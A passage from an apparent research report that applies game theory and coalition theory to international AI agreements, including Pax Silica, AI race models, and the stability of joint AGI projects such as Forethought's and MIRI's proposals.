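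The United States leads Pax Silica. According to Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026), the first signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that American officials announced further initiatives at an event in June.

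Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, said in June that it had 24 members and would continue to grow in a way "that we think makes sense for the group". Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) also quotes him calling it very flexible. Entry therefore seems to depend on the existing members, above all the United States. Leaving would be easy, since a political declaration does not bind a government as a treaty does, but a state that left might lose its part in practical projects, such as a $50 million logistics programme in Panama.

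Membership more than tripled in about six months, but this isn't clear evidence of a chain of entries. The United States is at the centre of the group and offers each new member access to American technology and investment, so a state could join without caring who else had. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed within days of each other, and both wanted American chips for their data centres. Evidence of a chain would require a case like Denmark's in 1963, where a state refused to join until a particular neighbour had.

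More states have signed the looser commitments. Of the 35 countries that endorsed the joint statement in June, at least eleven were not members of Pax Silica. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, and that questions remain about how they will finance a proposed $250 million fund and monitor their commitments. India is one of the ten, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The declaration's signatories therefore overlap with Pax Silica's members and do not form a separate bloc.

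China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, five months before the first Pax Silica signatures. The 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement together a year after the proposal, so the list of signatories doesn't show who persuaded whom. Some governments may have committed early in private and drawn in the rest, or China may have persuaded each of them separately.

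The two main groupings look more like rival coalitions than stages in the growth of a single one. Each might also encourage governments to join the other, if they fear being left without partners. But so far, the timing could just as well be explained by Washington and Beijing both wanting allies as AI became more important.

### Where the evidence of a chain is strongest

Denmark's refusal to enter the European Community without Britain is the clearest case of one state's entry depending on another's, and the spread of trade agreements is the best statistical evidence of such dependence. In both, staying outside became a greater disadvantage as others joined, and the theory predicts chains of entries under that condition. Israel very probably left UNESCO in response to the American departure. States probably left the UN Industrial Development Organization partly because others had left and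 partly because of budget cuts.

Spain's exit from CERN, the exits from the whaling commission and most of the 387 recorded withdrawals are better explained as independent decisions. The evidence is inconclusive for Canada's exit from Kyoto, the states that joined ITER from 2003, the ratifications of the Montreal Protocol and the growth of Pax Silica. In each case, a shared deadline, a cheaper design, new funding or an American offer could also explain the dates.

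None of the cases shows a large coalition holding together because its members feared that one exit would lead to others. Such a case would be hard to recognise, since the members would stay. ITER comes closest to a practical alternative, because its members wrote the cost of leaving into the agreement instead of relying on that fear.

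## Game-theoretic models of AI races and agreements

Researchers have also built models with payoffs designed for AI, most of them since 2025. In these models, the first player to finish gains an advantage over the others, and careless development can ruin everyone. Nearly all the models have two players, usually representing the United States and China or two leading firms.

In these models, the players mostly choose how fast to develop AI, not whether to join or leave an agreement. But several of the models show what a player would do if its rival stopped holding back, and a state would need to reason the same way before leaving a joint AGI project.

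### A single choice between racing and holding back

The simplest model comes from the research organisation RAND. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) have two identical countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

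If its rival holds back, a country gains by accelerating when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.3 and c is 1, so the left side is 1.6. If both countries hold back, each can expect 6. If only one accelerates, it can expect 6.6 and its rival 3.4. If both accelerate, each can expect 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

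If c is 2, accelerating alone yields only 5.6, so neither country wants to accelerate first. But a race is also stable, because a country whose rival has accelerated incurs c anyway, and holding back would only lower its own chance of winning.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses develops more slowly but safely, so it can still win. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of C, which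 may exceed 1.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states. When C lies between the two values, there are two stable outcomes, one where both states race and one where both pause. Which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other.

| Conditions | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
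| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner (W = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Uncertainty favours a pause because cutting corners then does less to raise a state's chance of winning.

A state with a large lead may pause while its rival races. Under the conditions in the first row, a frontrunner that would win 95 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice pauses whatever its rival does. The rival still races unless C is above 3.9. A leading state's restraint may therefore fail to bring a weaker state into an agreement.

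Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and AI summits as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. This suggests that C is rising, but the evidence does not measure C, so we cannot tell from it how close any government is to one of these thresholds.

### When one side breaks the agreement

In both of these models, the countries move once and at the same time, so they cannot react to each other. In a second version, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each holds back as long as the other does, but if one accelerates, both race from the next round on.

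The effect of this threat depends on how soon the rival responds. We use the earlier numbers with c = 1, assume that AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in any year, and ignore what the countries earn from ordinary AI in the meantime. A country that accelerates first loses 1 from the added danger. Its head start is worth 1.6, but only if AGI arrives before its rival responds.

| Time until the rival responds | Chance that AGI arrives first | Expected value of the head start | Net gain from accelerating |
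|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 30% | 0.48 | −0.52 |
| Two years | 51% | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| Three years | 66% | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| No response | 100% | 1.60 | 0.60 |

A myopic country would accelerate because it would assume that its rival would not respond. A farsighted country would hold back if it expected a response within two years, but would accelerate if the response would take three years.

The model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* begins with two blocs that already have an agreement. Each can comply or secretly break it, and if the other bloc finds out, it abandons the agreement too. Compliance by both is worth 1 to each, winning the race is worth U(W), and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. The agreement is stable if

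U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

P(doom) is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the probability that the first bloc to defect wins the race. P(W|D) depends on the expected response, because a fast response leaves the defector with a smaller lead.

In the paper's example, winning is worth 1.5 and P(doom) is 10 per cent, so a bloc defects only if it has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Defecting would be worth 0.81 if quick detection held that chance to 60 per cent, and about 1.22 if slow detection raised it to 90 per cent. If winning were worth 2, a 56 per cent chance would be enough for the bloc to defect.

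The paper also states that the agreement is stable, whatever the defector's chance of winning, if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), but its own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). In the example, that is 33 per cent instead of 67 per cent, so the paper understates how often its model predicts stability. But it also treats losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe, and breaking the agreement would be more tempting if losing were less bad.

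Stricter enforcement does not necessarily make the agreement more stable. If chips physically prevented forbidden training, a bloc that found a way around the controls would gain a larger lead, because the controls would still restrict its rival's chips. Under an agreement that relied only on detecting violations, the rival could respond at once.

The paper treats entry as another round of the same game, with one bloc possibly ahead. In the example, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.08 from a race, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. The weaker bloc expects 0.27 from a race, so it could offer the leader concessions worth 0.08 and still be much better off. Such concessions resemble the payments that enlarge some climate coalitions.

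### Restraint without an agreement

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

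They find that the firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, a race is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with safety research instead. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Greater patience and faster safety research both favour restraint.

In one of their numerical examples, simplified here so that the risk is constant whenever development is ahead of safety, the middle range of risk runs from 0.5 to 1. At a risk of 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 0.400 times current profits to each firm. Racing would be worth 0.417 times current profits if the rival never responded, but only 0.345 if it responded at once. In this range, a firm whose rival is racing does best to race too, so the threat to race in response is credible.

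In practice, a firm may hide a new model until it deploys it. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the longest delay in disclosure at which restraint can last. In the simplified example, it is about 0.61 units of time at a risk of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a risk of 0.6. Restraint therefore needs much faster disclosure when the danger is moderate than when it is severe. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, track their internal research.

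Their related paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also links restraint to the speed of monitoring. If monitoring speed is at or below a threshold, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, which is certain to happen.

### An agreement that a country can refuse

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a step in which a country can reject the agreement. Two countries, one about six months behind the other, consider pausing frontier AI development. The leader proposes how intensively to monitor the pause, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then complies or secretly advances. A country that discovers a violation in time can restart its own programme or keep waiting.

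In Gan's example, the payoffs before monitoring costs are as follows:

- 2.5 to each country if both pause
- 3.2 to a country that advances without a response
- 0.6 to a country that waits while its rival advances
- 1.0 to each country if both race.

A country that ignored the response would compare 3.2 with 2.5 and advance. But its rival would restart after discovering the violation, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The violator would then get 1.0 too. If q is the probability of discovery in time, a country complies when

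1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5

This requires q to be at least 32 per cent. The threat therefore deters cheating even if monitors miss two out of three violations.

The agreement becomes harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up with the leader sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, but less than six if it started two years in. The monitors would then have to find violations faster, which costs more.

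At the start, sufficient monitoring costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, which is better than racing. After two years, it would cost 1.80 and leave only 0.70, so both would prefer to race. In this example, racing becomes the better choice at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay this to month 31.8, and both countries committing to the same level of safety research would delay it to month 25.5.

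An agreement between close rivals is even harder. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but remained six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring the follower would take so much monitoring that the countries would refuse the agreement from the start.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. More generally, the threat to restart can fail if a race is too dangerous. In the example, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country advances and 40 per cent if both do. If the second figure were 60 per cent, restarting would be worth 0.4 to the injured country and waiting would be worth 0.6, so it would keep waiting. No amount of monitoring would then deter a violator, because discovery would not lead the injured country to restart.

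This problem appears when Gan uses the risks from the scenario behind the paper's development model. With those risks, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. In RAND's model, by contrast, a second racer adds no danger, so racing is always the injured country's best choice.

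### What a race changes

The climate models in earlier sections have no end point, so even distant losses can deter a patient state from leaving a coalition. In a race, AGI may arrive before those losses begin, so deterrence also requires the remaining members to be able to respond quickly.

Sharing benefits with outsiders has a different effect when there is a prize for winning. Outsiders have less reason to join a climate treaty if they benefit from it anyway. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, competitors have less reason to race if the loser receives more of the benefits. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the value of C at which a mutual pause becomes stable. A joint AGI project that shared its benefits widely might therefore attract fewer members but also provoke fewer rivals.

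The prize can also draw players into a race that they expect to harm them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Under some conditions, welfare improves if firms consolidate or use devices that commit them to restraint. Consolidation, like a joint project, reduces the number of competitors, but governments deciding whether to merge their programmes would also have to consider who would leave afterwards.

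The shared catastrophe gives each state more reason to keep an agreement, but it can also make other states unwilling to respond to a violation. The members of Masoudi's climate treaty faced a milder version of this problem.

### The missing model with several states

The models differ in whether a player chooses to take part and in how they handle the response to a defection.

| Model | Players | Choice of membership | Response to a defection |
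|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, single choice | two countries | none | none |
| Abraham and colleagues, repeated | two countries | none | both race for good |
| Roussel and colleagues | two states | none | none |
| *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | two blocs | entry, in outline | the other bloc also defects, by assumption |
| Fudenberg and Koh | two firms | none | each firm chooses its best response |
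| Gan | two countries | accept or refuse | the injured country chooses whether to restart |

There appears to be no published model of which coalitions would last when three or more states can choose to join or leave an AI agreement. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both list more players as a future extension. Based on an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to make a moratorium harder to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race in which a catastrophe would ruin both players. It says its main qualitative result should hold with more players, but it also leaves the formal treatment to later research.

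Other work on AGI strategy has the same limit. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a series of interactions between the United States and China. *Who's Driving?* (2025) derives conditions for cooperation in a dynamic AGI race where the benefits of safety investment spread between players, but it addresses the pace of development, not the membership of a coalition.

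*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) offers the closest model with many players, and it concerns agreements on ethical AI research. Members of a group decide whether to contribute, and the agreement succeeds only if enough of them do, which resembles a minimum-participation clause. If it fails, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have. But the model uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful behaviour spreads through a population, so the players do not work out how others would react if someone left.

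*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a repeated AI race to more than two companies. In each round, a company can develop safely or take a faster route that raises its own risk of a setback. After a hidden number of rounds, the company that has progressed furthest wins a prize, and tied companies share it. The companies cannot form alliances. Dollinger's contests, described earlier, combine alliances with a prize, but they are not about AI and do not include a shared catastrophe.

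*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) also applies coalition theory to AI, but its agents are pieces of software working together rather than governments competing to build AGI. It examines how these agents would divide themselves into groups. One of its tests requires that no agent would rather move to another group, whether or not that group would accept it.

Writers on AI treaties have discussed membership without modelling it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes how one could treat the main countries as rational actors with numerical beliefs about the risks, the benefits and their chances of winning, but it discusses these factors only qualitatively. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that an agreement could work without every country, because a coalition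 that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could restrain outsiders. A formal model would also have to show that the coalition's members would stay in it.

Two-player models cannot settle that question. If one of two states leaves an agreement, the other has no partner left, so the coalition ends. If one of three states leaves, the other two must decide whether to continue together.

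If one of three states left an agreement in order to race, the other two's decision whether to race would depend on how much danger each additional racer creates. If one racer creates the full risk by itself, as in RAND's model, the other two would gain no safety by holding back, and both would race. If each new racer adds to the danger, as in Gan's model, they might keep their agreement, and the state that left would keep its head start.

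## What foresight does to membership of a joint AGI project

Since nobody seems to have modelled which coalitions of several states would last in an AGI race, we worked out two simple cases. In one, outsiders benefit from the joint project, as they would if it mainly made AI safer. In the other, blocs of states compete for a single prize, and whatever one bloc wins the others lose. Our calculations show how foresight would affect membership, but they don't forecast how many states would join a real project.

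### When outsiders benefit

In the ten-state example, a state that leaves the coalition of eight gains at first but loses later, so a member stays only if its discount factor is at least 0.853.

AGI shortens the period over which that loss builds up. Suppose that governments are perfectly patient, but that AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in any year and that its arrival ends the game. A payoff a year away then counts for 70 per cent of the same payoff now, because that is the chance that the game will still be going on. If each further exit takes a year, the effective discount factor is 0.70 and leaving pays. If each takes a month, the factor is about 0.97, and the prospect of further exits keeps all eight in. The break-even time t, in years, is given by

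0.7^t = 0.853

so the others must react about every five months.

The answer is the same if AGI freezes each state's payoff at its level on the day of arrival. With yearly reactions, a state that leaves has a 30 per cent chance of ending up with 51.5, a 21 per cent chance of 39.5 and a 49 per cent chance of 29.5. The average is 38.2, which is more than the 34 it would get by staying. With monthly reactions, the average falls to 30.4, which is less than it would get by staying.

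Five months is a fast reaction time for a government. Canada gave notice that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol ten years after the United States rejected it. Members of a joint AGI project could react sooner if the agreement let them cut their contributions at once and complete the legal withdrawal later.

### The race example

Suppose ten equal states compete for one prize worth 1. A bloc of m states wins with probability m² divided by the sum of the squares of all the blocs' sizes, and its members share the prize equally. Squaring the sizes makes pooling worthwhile, because a bloc of two is four times as likely to win as a single state.

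In the grand coalition, each state can expect 0.1. A state that left would face a bloc of nine and could expect only 1/82, or about 0.012. Under open membership, all ten states therefore stay in even under the static test, which assumes no foresight.

The founders may do better by closing the door. The next table shows what each founder can expect from an exclusive bloc.

| Founders | Each expects, if the excluded states stay apart | Each expects, if the excluded states unite |
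|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.115 |
| 7 | 0.135 | 0.121 |
| 8 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| 9 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A myopic bloc stops at three members, who expect 0.1875 each. But the seven states outside would then form their own bloc. If all seven joined it, each founder would get 0.052, about half of its share in the grand coalition. The outsiders would do better if only five of them united, which would give each founder 0.079. Founders who foresee this choose a bloc of seven, whose members expect 0.121 each, while the three states in the rival bloc expect 0.052 each.

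Seven members of the grand coalition would therefore gain by leaving together. The static test does not detect this because it checks one state at a time.

*Contractually Stable Alliances* (Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch, 2014) reports a similar result in a model of competing firms that form alliances to cut their production costs. When firms propose alliances in sequence, the first alliance includes roughly three-quarters of the industry. With eight firms, six join it and get a payoff of 56 each, while the two outside get 20 each. An alliance of all eight would give each firm 50.

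Open membership would defeat the seven states' plan. If they left and formed a new bloc that any state could join, each of the other three would gain by joining, and the bloc would soon have ten members again. A farsighted group would expect this and stay.

Foresight also stops the seven from shrinking their bloc further. Five of them could expel the other two and expect 0.132 each if those two formed their own bloc. But the two would do better to join the rival three, who would accept them, leaving two blocs of five with 0.1 for each state.

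### When rivalry is dangerous or costly

The calculations so far assume that rivalry between blocs wastes nothing. Suppose instead that it destroys the prize with probability p, for example because the blocs neglect safety. Each of the seven then expects 0.121 × (1 − p), so they prefer to include everyone if p is above about 17 per cent. Each member of a myopic bloc of three expects 0.1875 × (1 − p), so that bloc would include everyone only if p were above 47 per cent.

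The joint project might also lose the prize. If the chance of that were 10 per cent, the seven would include everyone only if rivalry raised it above about 25 per cent.

The 17 per cent threshold depends on equal shares. If the seven founders received larger shares than the other three states, a grand coalition could give all ten more than they would expect as rivals at any risk above zero. At a risk of 10 per cent, for example, rivalry is worth 0.109 to each founder and 0.047 to each of the other three, while a joint project could give them 0.12 and 0.053 respectively. This would require the founders to admit the other three states, and those states to accept smaller shares.

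The need to spend resources on competing also favours broader membership. *When does universal peace prevail?* (Bloch, Sánchez-Pagès and Soubeyran, 2006) analyses contests in which players spend resources to win a prize. A single player gains by leaving the grand coalition only if it expects nobody to follow. When coalitions form in sequence, the grand coalition is the only equilibrium outcome. In the race example, a bloc of seven can profit from competing because competing uses no resources. A real AGI race would be very expensive, which is a reason to expect broader membership than in the race example.

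Foresight can therefore enlarge or shrink a joint AGI project. When outsiders benefit and reactions are fast, it enlarges the stable coalition from three states to eight. In the race example, it enlarges an exclusive bloc from three states to seven, but with foresight, seven members of a grand coalition can also see how to gain by excluding the other three.

### Unequal states

The founders' ideal bloc in the race example holds about 71 per cent of the total strength, whatever the number of states. If members share the prize in proportion to their strength, and the outsiders unite, a bloc with a fraction x of the total gives its members the most per unit of strength when

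x / (x² + (1 − x)²)

is as large as possible, which happens at x = 1/√2. When strength is concentrated, a few countries may be enough.

Suppose a leader has 60 per cent of the strength, a runner-up has 20 per cent and eight smaller states have 2.5 per cent each. A myopic leader would go alone, expecting an 89 per cent chance of winning against nine separate rivals, but if the nine united, its chance would be only 69 per cent. A farsighted leader does best by inviting four of the smaller states, which brings the bloc to 70 per cent of total strength. The leader's expected share is then 0.72, compared with 0.71 in a bloc with the runner-up alone and 0.60 in a grand coalition.

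With foresight, the leader gains partners but not its main rival, and the other five states form a second bloc. The groupings now forming around Washington and Beijing have a similar structure. The leader would include everyone only if rivalry brought the same 17 per cent risk as before.

Differences between members can also undermine open membership. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) gives an example with four firms that can move freely between groups. Each firm's costs fall by a fixed amount for every member of its group, and this amount differs between firms. If the amounts are 1, 3, 5 and 6, the firm with the smallest amount ends up alone and the other three form a group. If the second firm's amount is 2 instead of 3, no arrangement is stable, because some firm always gains by moving. Keeping an AGI project open would therefore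 not guarantee that everyone joined, or even that its membership became stable.

### Secret violations and stolen know-how

A formal exit is public, but a member could also stay in the project and break the rules secretly. The others can't react until they find out. In the coalition of eight, with a 30 per cent yearly chance of AGI and monthly reactions after discovery, a member would be deterred from cheating only if the others would discover it within about six months.

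Whether they could do this depends on the size of the hidden site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. It cites work by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. As developers learn to do more with fewer chips, small hidden sites will become more dangerous, and the threat of a quick reaction will deter less.

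A leaver might also take knowledge from the project with it. In the coalition of eight, the chain of exits eventually lowers the leaver's payoff by 4.5 per round. If the leaver took knowledge worth 2 per round, the others would have to react about every three months instead of every five. If the knowledge were worth more than 4.5 per round, no reaction would be fast enough, because the leaver would be better off even after the others had left.

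The grand coalition is harder to break up in the race example. A state would benefit from leaving only if it were then more than three times as strong as each of the remaining nine. Most states could not become that strong by taking a few researchers or a set of research notes, but a complete copy of the project's best model might be enough. Protecting the model therefore matters more for stability than keeping every result secret.

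If research leaked to everyone, states would have less to fear from staying out, and the race example would become the case where outsiders benefit. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* suggests government subsidies to widen participation in such research. The states in an AGI project have no government above them, so the founders would have to pay the subsidy themselves.

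### Doubt about when AGI will arrive

The required reaction time depends heavily on when governments expect AGI.

| Chance that AGI arrives in any year | Longest time between exits that still keeps eight members in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2 months |
| 20% | 8.6 months |
| 30% | 5.4 months |
| 50% | 2.8 months |

Forecasts cover most of this range. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that some independent experts give median dates from 2028 to 2033 for AI that automates AI research. A government that used those dates for AGI, and assumed that the chance of it arriving was the same each year, would now put that yearly chance at between about 10 and 37 per cent. The others would then have to react within four months at one extreme and 18 months at the other.

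Disagreement between governments is a bigger problem than uncertainty within one. If reactions take six months, a state that puts the yearly chance of AGI at 50 per cent would leave, while one that puts it at 10 per cent would stay. A government that thought both figures equally likely would behave much like one that was sure of 30 per cent. If payoffs freeze when AGI arrives, the break-even reaction time for both of these governments is about five months.

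The early arrival of AGI also favours smaller blocs in the race example, because the excluded states may not have time to unite. If they have a 90 per cent chance of uniting before AGI arrives, the best bloc size for the founders is still seven. At 50 per cent it is five, and at 30 per cent it is four.

A project could try to slow AI development to give its members time to react. In *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Such a delay deters states from leaving only if it continues after one has left. If a departure restarts the race, the relevant date for superintelligence is the earlier one.

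According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the same plan would spread power across more companies and countries. This would strengthen deterrence, because more states could respond with their own systems if a member left, but it would also let more states leave without losing too much.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought proposes a joint AGI project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules. Members would need the project's approval and oversight to train a model with more than 10^27 operations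 outside it.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent. Later members and private investors could buy another 23 per cent. The last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", which include non-members that respect the training limit and do not attack members. Countries that lost this status would lose all AI-related trade.

This arrangement gives outsiders a share of the prize in return for not forming a rival bloc. In the race example, a rival bloc with a quarter of the total strength has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so it would do equally well by accepting 10 per cent of the prize. A weaker bloc would prefer that share, while a stronger one would rather race. Sharing the prize has the same purpose as reducing the winner's advantage, which makes a pause easier in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

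China is the hardest case. Half of the reserved equity would be distributed by population and half equally between countries, so China would get about 1 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that puts China's share of frontier chips at about 5.5 per cent. If that share measured China's strength, China would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of winning alone, and 1 per cent would be a good offer. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts Chinese models only about seven months behind American ones, which suggests that China is much stronger than its chip count implies. If its strength exceeded about 9 per cent of the total, China would do better to refuse. It might also refuse for security reasons that no share of profits would address.

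Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States. The example with unequal states shows why this could work. If the other nine states stay apart, the leader prefers a 60 per cent share of a joint project to racing alone only if the risk from rivalry is above about 33 per cent. If the nine have already united, a risk of 13 per cent is enough. The democracies could make their threat to build a rival system more believable by investing in it together, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

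The proposal also makes it hard for a founder to seize the project. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold only part of the encrypted model, if this is technically feasible. These measures would let the other founders react within hours, well within the five-month limit. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. A founder that broke the rules would then lose the others' chips but keep its own.

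But the draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* quotes, a state generally cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A government that wanted to leave would probably claim that right, and the others would have no agreed response. This is a serious gap for a project that depends on what members expect of one another.

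Forethought presents the proposal as tentative. Its author has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce AI systems that behave as intended.

### MIRI's defensive coalition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a halt, which is an alternative to building superintelligence together. MIRI's argument still matters for a joint AGI project, because Scher and colleagues' proposal would make a globally monitored development project one of the conditions for ending the halt. The members of the halt could found that project.

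MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that a serious enough threat makes older rivalries too dangerous to continue, and that the United States and China should see uncontrolled superintelligence as such a threat. The aim would be to defeat the threat, not just deter it, because some powerful actors might pursue superintelligence whatever the risk.

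The race example supports part of this argument. If governments believe that rivalry is dangerous enough, even the strongest group prefers to include everyone. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. That is below the 17 per cent threshold, but the threshold is based only on the loss of the prize. If a catastrophe also destroyed things that each state already had and valued as much as an equal share of the prize, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent. A government that doubted the danger would still prefer an exclusive bloc.

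The wartime comparison is weaker evidence about who would stay. Two of the alliances on MIRI's list lost important members before their wars ended. Venice made a separate peace with the Ottoman Empire in 1573, which ended the Holy League. Russia left the First World War in March 1918, but the other Allies fought on and won. The list also includes only alliances that formed, so we cannot tell from it how often rivals fail to unite against a common danger.

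If a state left an AI agreement in order to build superintelligence, it would become the main threat to the other members. They would have a stronger reason to act against it than wartime allies have against a state that leaves their alliance, since that state does not usually become the enemy. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore allows members to take "Protective Actions" against any state that develops superintelligence. These begin with sanctions and extend to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

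This changes how a leaver should expect the others to react. In the coalition of eight they leave too, whereas under MIRI's plan they stay together and try to stop the leaver. That threat is credible against a state with few chips and no nuclear weapons, but much less so against the United States or China. MIRI acknowledges that if one state dashes for superintelligence, others that have their own hardware and doubt they can stop it may abandon the agreement and race as well. The first state would then be deterred only if it expected them to catch up in time.

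MIRI warns that reluctance to join could also spread from country to country, because firms in prospective member states would not want to compete with firms that faced no restrictions. It proposes to counter this by giving members access to shared computing power and banning imports of AI services from non-members. The coalition would have some time to grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, whereas anyone else would take perhaps two years to catch up if the United States and China paused together.

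### Terms of entry

The rules for admitting new members should depend on which of the two cases a project resembles. Finus and Rundshagen found that exclusive membership helps when outsiders benefit, but in the race example it allows seven states to shut out the other three.

Forethought's draft invites everyone but lets a two-thirds vote exclude a willing applicant. The founders would together hold 67 per cent of the equity, just enough to carry that vote. Other states could therefore not rely on the invitation and would have a reason to look for other partners. The founders could reduce the fear of exclusion by fixing the admission criteria and the price of equity in advance, and by giving up the power to refuse a state that met the criteria.

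Making any one state indispensable is risky. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that if a halt could end only once a certain state had joined the global project, that state would have considerable influence over how long it lasted. Russia gained similar power over the Kyoto Protocol.

### Terms of exit and notice

In the model of Mauleon and colleagues, the grand alliance is stable if leaving requires the consent of every partner, whether or not firms are farsighted. With at least eight firms, it is not stable if a simple majority can approve an exit, because a large group can then leave the rest behind. A two-thirds rule would not solve this in the race example, where seven of the ten states could outvote the other three. Only unanimity would protect every state, because even nine states would gain by dropping the tenth.

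A legal requirement for consent would not stop a government that controlled its own data centres from leaving. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a departing state to hand over or disable its large clusters of chips during a 12-month notice period. This would remove most of the gain from leaving, but it relies on the cooperation of a state that may be planning to race. They also mention kill switches, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These would be more reliable because the remaining members could use them without the leaver's help.

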